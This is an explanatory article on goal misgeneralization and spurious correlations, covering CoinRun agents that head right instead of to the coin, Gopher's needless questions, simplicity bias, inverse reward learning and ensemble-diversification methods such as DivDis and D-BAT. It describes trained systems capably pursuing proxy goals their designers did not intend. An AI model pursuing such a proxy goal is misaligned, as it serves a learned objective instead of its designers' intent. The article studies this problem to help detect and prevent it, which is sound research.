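# Diverse models and the choice between intended and proxy goals that training cannot tell apart

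## Two rules that fit every training example

A designer trains a machine-learning system on inputs labelled with the right answers, or in an environment that rewards the right outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. The designer has an intended rule in mind, but the procedure has access to it only through those answers and rewards. Sometimes a different and often easier rule, called a proxy rule, gives the same answers throughout training. Both rules then earn the same score, so the system may learn the proxy rule instead. Nobody notices until the system receives an input for which the two rules give different answers.

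The usual illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is an imagined set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can do well on these photographs by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a stricter version in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so "classify the animal" and "classify the background" both score perfectly on the training set.

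If even a few training photographs show cows on sand, the background rule gets them wrong, which is at least weak evidence against it. If none do, the intended and proxy rules agree on every training example, and the data contain no such evidence. This is called perfect confounding, or complete correlation in some papers. A cow in the desert is a distinguishing situation, an input on which the two rules give different answers. One such photograph with its correct label would be enough to rule out the background rule.

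Real datasets come close to this. Lee and colleagues point to a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, and it then does worse on patients who still need a diagnosis. Large vision-language models train on far more varied images, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) hypothesizes that such correlations persist there too, and offers a benchmark to measure how much the models rely on them.

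### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises for systems that act. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent towards whatever behaviour earns reward. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

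They then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agents could still play the game, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a policy that picks at random among moves to the right and gets the coin by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues, using a different baseline, likewise found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would, so these results don't rule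 out a weak pull towards the coin. The experiment is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the problem to policymakers.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar level. In a failure of capability generalization, the agent acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward $R'$ that differs from the training reward $R$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

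The formal version has to say what "acts capably towards some goal" means. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in one run. On the first, an agent pursuing some reward function $r$ produced $\tau$. On the second, a "device" $d$ produced it, meaning a fixed policy that optimizes nothing. Each explanation averages over its possibilities, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

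$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{r} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid r)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(r), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward under $R$ is low in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the goals $r$ that the policy seems to pursue: $\eta_{\text{agt}}(r\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid r)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(r)$.

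Langosco and colleagues checked this on a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 when it got stuck. In a game the size of CoinRun, the sums become intractable and a sensible prior over objectives is hard to write down, so in practice researchers make the diagnosis by watching what the agent does.

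Armstrong and colleagues give a plainer definition. Write $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that maximizes $R$, $\mathcal{E}$ for the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ for the new ones. The agent's policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if, for some $R'$,

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

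This can happen without reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system, and adds that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting (otherwise the failure is one of capability). In one case, the language model Gopher was shown ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. The rules "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least once" fit all ten examples equally well. Given "6 + 2", Gopher responded with "What's 6?" before answering.

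These definitions describe the outcome. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the kind of training level that permits it. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

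$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If a game level doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, training on it never discourages a model from pursuing the proxy goal optimally. Perfect confounding in a game means that every training level is of this kind.

### The set of rules that fit

Two rules make for a tidy story, but real data usually leave more than two standing. A candidate rule is any rule that fits the training data, and Lee and colleagues define the whole collection of them. Take a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible predictors and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the average loss of predictor $f$ on data from the distribution $p$. The ε-optimal set is

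$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\mid \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A closely related set, the Rashomon set, contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best model's loss. If the best loss is zero, the two sets are the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that many practical problems have many almost equally accurate models, and notes that there is no basis for treating any of them as the truth. Under perfect confounding, the proxy rule is in the Rashomon set even when ε = 0.

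Testing on data held back from training, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help here. The held-back cows also stand on grass, so every member of the set passes. As Lee and colleagues put it, the source data give insufficient reason to prefer any member over another.

Nobody can list the full set of fitting rules for a neural network, either. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls computing the set exactly generally intractable, and works with the models that repeated training runs reach. Those models can differ in their predictions, or in the input features behind the predictions. An ensemble is a group of models trained for one task and used or compared together. It is therefore a sample from the set of fitting rules, and the training procedure makes some rules much more likely to appear in it than others.

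### Why training settles on the easier rule

Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to settle on some fitting rules over others. It determines which rule the method learns when several fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues argue that almost any real problem has the other ingredients of goal misgeneralization, a varied training environment and a proxy that correlates with the goal, so whether it happens depends mostly on inductive bias.

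The best-studied inductive bias in neural networks is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the easiest of several rules that fit the data. Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that this bias can be extreme. They stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their outputs. One of the four scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to tell the cars from the trucks.

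On synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and ignored complex features that predicted it perfectly. Ordinary ensembles did not fix this, because their independently trained members all relied on the same simplest feature. Agreement among the members is therefore weak evidence that the feature is the right one.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved the mechanism for a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They studied a two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on whether two inputs match, while a third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the true signal stays suppressed. If λ shrinks quickly enough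 as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. They also have preliminary evidence that with a fixed λ, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut as well.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule $p$ that minimizes

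$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{*}\,\|\,p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description, $N$ is the number of examples, and the last factor measures how much worse the rule predicts labels than the true distribution $p^{*}$ does. As $N$ grows, a complex rule that predicts better eventually pays for its extra length. Under perfect confounding it does not predict better. The second term is the same for both rules, so the shorter one wins at every $N$, and another million photographs of cows on grass change nothing.

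However, we can't always tell in advance which rule is easier. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents on coloured shapes, using the same learning algorithm, but found that shape generally influenced behaviour more than colour. The two experiments differed in their mazes and objects, among other things, and these differences were apparently enough to reverse the result.

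### The intended rule and the learned rule

The yellow gem also separates the question of which rule the designer intended from the question of which rule this model learned. People often treat these as the same question.

The second is an empirical question about the model, and researchers can make progress on it by building situations where the two rules lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" could both explain the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". Brown and Young did this on a larger scale, testing 108 agents in 276 new environments, each containing a pair of objects. Nothing in training had constrained the agents' choices between these objects, but they had learned something coherent, since a single score per object predicted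 which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

Identifying a model's goal can be harder than this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues argue that whether such behaviour reflects a second goal or a lapse in competence often cannot be determined from behaviour alone, and they also examine the model's internal representations. Still, this is a question about the model, and better experiments on the model can help answer it.

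Experiments on the model cannot show what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues count the gem case as goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines. If the designer wanted yellow things, the same agent did well. Training a hundred such agents and counting how many choose the gem would measure what this training procedure tends to produce, but the count would be the same whichever object the designer had in mind.

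Most models can learn the same unintended rule. When they are trained to recognise cows, for example, the background is easier to learn than the animal. Perhaps in some domains designers usually want simple rules, so the rule most models learn is probably the intended one. But that conclusion depends on a fact about designers that the labelled data does not contain.

The thesis is that a diverse set of models can reveal the candidate rules, particularly with methods that push models to differ, but choosing among those rules takes outside information, such as a label for the cow in the desert or a person who tells a CoinRun agent which of two goals was meant. The thesis would be wrong if some feature of the candidates themselves, such as their simplicity or how many models converge on them, reliably identified the intended rule without any assumption about what the designer wanted.

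## Checking whether the training data can separate the rules

Before training a hundred models, a designer can ask whether the labels hold any evidence for the intended rule over the proxy. Bayes' rule answers this exactly. Write $h_I$ for the intended rule, $h_P$ for the proxy rule, and $D$ for a training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. If labelling errors are independent, the odds on the proxy after seeing $D$ are

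$$\frac{P(h_P\mid D)}{P(h_I\mid D)}=\frac{P(h_P)}{P(h_I)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,h_P)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,h_I)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the odds before any data. Each factor in the product is the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules assign to one label. If those two probabilities are equal for every label, every factor is 1 and the odds stay at their starting value, however large $n$ is.

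Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that the labels in the cow-and-camel set track the background rather than the animal, and labellers get 5% of photographs wrong. Under either rule, a photograph of a cow on grass gets the label "cow" with probability 0.95 and "camel" with probability 0.05, so the observer is still 90% sure after a million such photographs.

Now add one cow on sand, labelled "cow". That label has probability 0.95 under the animal rule and 0.05 under the background rule, so the odds fall from 9 to 9/19, and the probability of the background rule drops to about 32%. A second such photograph takes the odds to 9/361 and the probability to about 2.4%. In general, if $k$ distinguishing examples carry the intended rule's label and $m$ carry the proxy's, the odds are

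$$9\times 19^{\,m-k},$$

and the number of ordinary photographs doesn't appear in the formula at all.

The figure of 19 depends on labellers being as careful with odd photographs as with ordinary ones. If they glance at the sand and mislabel 40% of such cows, one example moves the observer only from 90% to about 86%. For training data to be unable to separate the rules, they must also give the same probabilities, not just the same answers. If the true error rate is 5%, an animal rule that predicts 5% errors will fit the data better than a background rule that predicts 10%, but a background rule that also predicts 5% will fit equally well.

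A held-out set from the same source doesn't help separate the rules if they agree on every example in it. It can still give an upper bound on how common distinguishing examples are in that source. If 10,000 held-out photographs include no cow on sand and no camel on grass, such photographs probably make up less than 0.03% of the source. That bound doesn't carry over to the setting where the classifier will be used.

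### Finding the examples where the rules part

To check a real dataset, a designer first has to name the features that could produce the labels, such as the animal, the background, the camera or a photographer's watermark. It is easy to miss one. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) cites networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down. A designer who didn't already suspect posture would have no reason to count how often it matches the diagnosis.

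The next step is to record each feature, for every example or for a sample, and count the combinations. An invented set of 10,000 photographs might look like this:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4,950 | 50 |
| Camel | 50 | 4,950 |

The agreement share is the fraction of examples on which the proxy $h$ and the intended rule $h^{*}$ give the same answer, here 0.99. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define it for a data distribution $D$ as

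$$r_D^{h}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,h^{*}(x)=h(x)\,]$$

and call it the spurious ratio. A share of 1 is perfect confounding. With two equally common classes, a share of 0.5 means that the proxy is useless for predicting the label. A share of 0 means that the proxy is always wrong, which separates the rules as well as any dataset could.

Comparing labels with backgrounds cannot distinguish real exceptions, such as a cow on sand, from labelling errors, so someone has to look at the animal in each apparent exception. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfectly confounded set would show an agreement of about 0.95. The remaining 5% would be mislabelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Both rules assign those labels a probability of 0.05, so they are not evidence for one rule over the other.

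A designer can also search for exceptions without naming a feature. Bayat and colleagues use a method called cross-risk minimization, which trains two networks on random halves of the data and flags the examples in each half that the network trained on the other half gets wrong. The designer can then inspect the flagged examples. If there are none, the networks may have learned to recognize the animal, or they may have learned the background and the data contained no exceptions.

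### An agreement share of 1 and one of 0.99

At 0.99, the choice between the two rules should be easy. Perhaps 5 of the 100 exceptions in the table carry wrong labels, leaving a net 90 factors of 1/19 against the background rule. The two rules predict the same labels for the other 9,900 photographs, so all the evidence comes from 1% of the data.

A neural network could learn more than two rules, however. The rule "go by the background, except in these 100 photographs" fits the training set as well as the intended rule does, so the training data again cannot separate them. This time a held-out set can help, because about one in a hundred of its photographs will be an exception that is not on the list.

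Bayat and colleagues built a small version of this problem. The core feature matched the label in every training example, and the proxy matched it in 90% of them. They made the proxy five times larger than the core feature so that the model would learn the proxy faster. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the proxy first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, where the proxy didn't match the label. It then did well on new exceptions too. When each input also contained its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero, which left nothing to push it towards the core feature.

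They also proved a version for linear models. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough proxy, predictions on new inputs follow the proxy with probability tending to 1. This can happen even when the proxy matches barely more than half of the training labels. Training accuracy is perfect with or without the noise, so a designer can't use it to determine which kind of model training produced.

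Simulations in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggest that training favours whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise, which would explain why a network memorises some examples even when the core feature is available. In the table, the background rule leaves 100 examples to memorise. The animal rule leaves every photograph in which the animal is too blurred to classify. If there are 300 of those, the background rule reaches zero training error with less memorisation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to a small portion of a network's neurons, and connects this with high accuracy on exceptions in training and poor accuracy on them in testing.

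A learner can also ignore the exceptions, as the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed did. It received fresh examples at every step, so it had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Their proof holds only if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input variables.

A designer who finds a share of 0.99 therefore needs to set aside some of the exceptions before training and measure accuracy on them. On CelebA, a standard set of celebrity photographs, Bayat and colleagues report that a model trained in the ordinary way has an average accuracy of 95.6%, but 47.2% on the group where it does worst. Giving the exceptions more weight in training can narrow this gap, but that is impossible when the share is exactly 1, because the data then contains no exceptions.

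### Learning a reward from behaviour

The same algebra applies when the data are actions instead of labels. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and works back to the reward that the agent is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal, and treated the size of that set as a key difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward vector $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

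$$(P_{\pi}-P_{a})(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The constraints mean that switching to another action for one step never increases the expected discounted reward. They are linear in $R$, so the rewards that satisfy them usually fill a region. $R=0$ always satisfies them, because every action then earns zero reward.

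*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two rewards lead to the same policy and the same trajectories, the observations have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can distinguish them. Any data are equally likely under either reward, which gives the same factor of 1 as in the photographs example.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them changes no choice in any environment. Amin and Singh focus on rewards that would lead to different choices in other environments. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$, which lies on the way, also gives a small reward. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities, because an agent that heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is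 at most 4 steps away must get some reward from $y$.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can redesign the environment at will can recover the rewards of $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$, up to the harmless changes of scale, with only on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ such experiments. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst state. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the gamble until the agent is indifferent. When Amin and Singh tested single mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, even the best maze left an error above 5 on a reward whose maximum was 10.

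All this assumes that the agent acts optimally, and people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. Somebody who eats cake every evening may like cake and plan well, or hate cake and plan in a way that gets them what they hate. The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so more mazes are not guaranteed to help here.

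An observer who knows an AI's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise some outcome. They describe two internal models the AI could have, both of which predict a 40% success rate for treatment A and 60% for treatment B in training. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model now predicts 20% for A and 80% for B, and the other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes rules a choice out, which is more likely when the new condition was already common in training.

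### Whether a preference for simple rules settles the matter

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in the mid-twentieth century. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the examined emeralds are also grue, so they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after $t$. The date in its definition is not enough to dismiss "grue" as contrived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman himself favored "green" because people have used it in far more past predictions, a reason based on human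 practice rather than on the emeralds.

A preference for simpler rules can help or do harm, depending on whether the intended rule or the proxy is simpler. Many readers will feel that "green" wins because it is simpler. Machine learning makes this preference precise by giving each rule a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This gives little weight to "cow, except in photographs from 2031" and countless other unwanted rules. But the preference only sets the starting odds, and perfectly confounded data leave the odds on the proxy unchanged at $2^{L_I-L_P}$. If the background rule is ten bits shorter than the animal rule, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the background.

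A rule's length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts lengths by a bounded amount, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the bound can be arbitrarily large. Perfectly confounded data can't outweigh even a small shift, so the usual defence, that enough data will outweigh it, fails here.

They also worked out which explanations of a person's behaviour a simplicity preference would favour. One of the simplest pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another pairs a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so simplicity can't separate a person's real values from their exact opposite. They proved these results for any language in which operations like flipping a sign are short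 to write. They also argued at length that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, but labelled this a conjecture.

People still guess each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. They want to find a minimal set of these "normative assumptions" and build it into the learner. For a learner without such assumptions, Lee and colleagues recommend spreading belief as widely as possible over the rules that fit the training data, with some weight on many rules that reflect different inductive biases.

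## Producing candidate rules that differ

Training the same network several times and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, produces few different rules because every run has the same inductive bias. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small colour photograph. In training, every block matched the label perfectly. They trained 32 networks from different seeds and tested them on images in which only one block still matched. When that block was the digit, the best of the 32 scored 99.7%. For each of the other blocks, the best score was between 50.0% and 51.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

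The networks could use the other blocks. When the house number was the only block that predicted the label in training, the same kind of network reached 89.7% on it. Teney and colleagues also tried several standard regularisation methods, and none raised the best score on a neglected block above 54.9%.

Ensembles trained on ordinary photographs agree too. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained five classifiers on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs, and counted the distinct answers the five gave to each image. The average was 1.05 on ordinary test photographs and 1.09 on slightly corrupted ones. Some of this agreement is due to the classifiers being right, and they also shared all but their last two layers, which limits how much they could differ. Still, varying the training settings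 as well as the seeds raised the average on corrupted photographs only to 1.11.

This matters most when the shared rule is the wrong one. Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched bird from the training set, so the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest of a model's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their method, DivDis (short for "Diversify and Disambiguate"), scored 82.4%, also with two members.

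DivDis had extra help from unlabelled images that included mismatched birds, and from 16 labels used to choose the better of its two members. The labels don't explain the gap, because the ordinary ensemble reached only 36.0% when Lee and colleagues chose one of its members in the same way. Neither of those members had learned a good rule for birds. The remaining explanations are the training method and the unlabelled images, and the method can't work without the images.

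### Training heads to answer independently

DivDis starts with a labelled training set and a second set of inputs without labels, ideally from the setting where the system will be used. One network turns each image into a list of features, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn those features into an answer. Each head is a candidate rule, and training adjusts all the heads at once to reduce the sum of three losses.

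The label loss is the standard classification loss, which is low when a head gives high probability to the correct label. Minimizing it keeps every head consistent with the training data.

The diversity loss applies to the unlabelled images. For heads $i$ and $j$ with answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, it is the mutual information between the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

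This compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads answered independently. It is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

A head can keep this loss low by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled image, because a constant prediction has zero mutual information with every other head's predictions. The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y))$, discourages this by penalising a head when its overall mix of predictions differs from an expected mix $p(y)$, for instance the mix of labels in the training set. On the confounded Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 77.5% without this term and 82.4% with it.

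The designer weights the diversity loss and the third loss relative to the label loss. A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. After training, someone picks a head, for example by labelling a few images on which the heads differ.

Lee and colleagues ask for heads that are independent, not just heads that disagree, because two heads can disagree while relying on the same feature. If one head classifies images by background, a second head, which they call an "adversary", could do the same but reverse its answer on every unlabelled image. The two would disagree on the whole unlabelled set, but the second would add nothing to the list of candidate rules. Mutual information is high in this case because each head's answer determines the other's. With two equally common classes, total opposition gives 1 bit, the same as total agreement. An animal head and a background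 head have zero mutual information on a set with equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

### What the heads learn in the four-quadrant example

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a square. All the training points of class 0 lie in the top-left quadrant and all those of class 1 in the bottom-right. The unlabelled points cover all four quadrants. At least three simple rules fit the training data:

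| Rule | Top left (training) | Bottom right (training) | Top right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above or below | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which side of the diagonal | 0 | 1 | half 0, half 1 | half 0, half 1 |

The intended rule here is "left or right". Ordinary training finds something like the diagonal, which blends the other two rules and gets three quarters of the points right if they are spread evenly over the square.

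With two heads, DivDis first reduces the label loss, and at that stage both heads resemble the ordinary solution. The mutual information then falls, and the heads diverge until each relies on a different coordinate. One head ends up far more accurate than the ordinary network, but the training procedure doesn't identify it as the intended one. Lee and colleagues also trained 20 heads, each restricted to a straight-line boundary. Together they covered the whole range of lines that fit the training points, including the diagonal.

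They then added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so that the intended rule made some mistakes on the training data and was harder to learn than "above or below". DivDis still found both rules. This is encouraging because the intended rule is often the harder one to learn, but the test was simple, since points in a square have only two coordinates.

### Training models one after another to disagree

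D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, asks for disagreement directly. It trains a first model $h_1$ in the ordinary way and then leaves it alone. A second model $h_2$ has to fit the same labels and also pay a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for agreeing with $h_1$ on each unlabelled input $\tilde x$. For two classes the penalty is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\left(p^{(0)}_{h_1}p^{(1)}_{h_2}+p^{(1)}_{h_1}p^{(0)}_{h_2}\right),$$

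where $p^{(y)}_{h}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to class $y$. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Say the first model goes by the background and gives a cow on sand a 90% chance of being a camel. If the second model does the same, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If it gives "cow" 90%, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A third model would pay for agreeing with either of the first two, and so on.

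D-BAT searches for the rule that fits the training set but disagrees most with the first model on the unlabelled inputs, and adds it to the ensemble. Nobody has the correct answers for those inputs, but if some rule is correct both there and on the training set, the first model's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most its disagreement with the rule D-BAT searches for.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but found that this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and lose the simplest one. They want to keep the simplest rule among the candidates because nobody knows in advance that it is the proxy.

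They prove that the method works in a small case. Let $C$ and $S$ be two features, such as colour and shape, that each take the value 0 or 1 and always equal the label in training. The first model has learned to answer with $C$. The unlabelled inputs are the two combinations that never occur in training, $(C,S)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. To disagree with the first model on these, the second has to answer 0 and 1 respectively, which are the values of $S$. Since $S$ also equals the label on the training combinations, the second model has learned a pure shape rule.

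In the proof, which uses two binary features, "use shape" and "use colour, but reverse it on unfamiliar inputs" are the same function. The two rules differ on real images, where the second may be easier to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that if telling the unlabelled set from the training set is easier than learning a new feature, the second model can do that instead. They first tried to avoid needing a separate unlabelled set by searching near each training point for a small change that makes the models disagree. This worked on points in a plane but not on images, because deep networks are so sensitive that a tiny change can nearly always make them disagree.

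In their experiments, the second model often found the other feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour, then tested on digits with random colours. A model trained the ordinary way got 12.3% right, and the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, accuracy on the vehicles rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. In both cases they chose the better model using labelled validation images with the confounding removed, so these figures depend on a good choice between the models as well as on the models themselves.

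### Independence against opposition

Pagliardini and colleagues use the four quadrants to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They fix the first model to "above or below" and draw their unlabelled points only from the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. "Left or right" then gives the opposite answer from the first model on every unlabelled point, so the mutual information between the two is at its maximum. A method that minimises mutual information would therefore choose the diagonal, whereas D-BAT would choose "left or right".

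The calculation is correct, but it depends on leaving out two quadrants. The unlabelled points in the DivDis experiment covered all four, so the two rules agreed on half the points and disagreed on the other half. Their mutual information was then zero and DivDis had every reason to find them. More generally, suppose that both classes are equally common and that a fraction $q$ of the unlabelled inputs are distinguishing situations, split evenly between the two possible disagreements. The mutual information between the intended and proxy rules, in bits, is

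$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is 0 when $q$ is one half and 1 when $q$ is 0 or 1. If one in ten unlabelled photographs is a distinguishing situation, the value is about 0.53. Another pair of rules that nobody cares about may well score lower.

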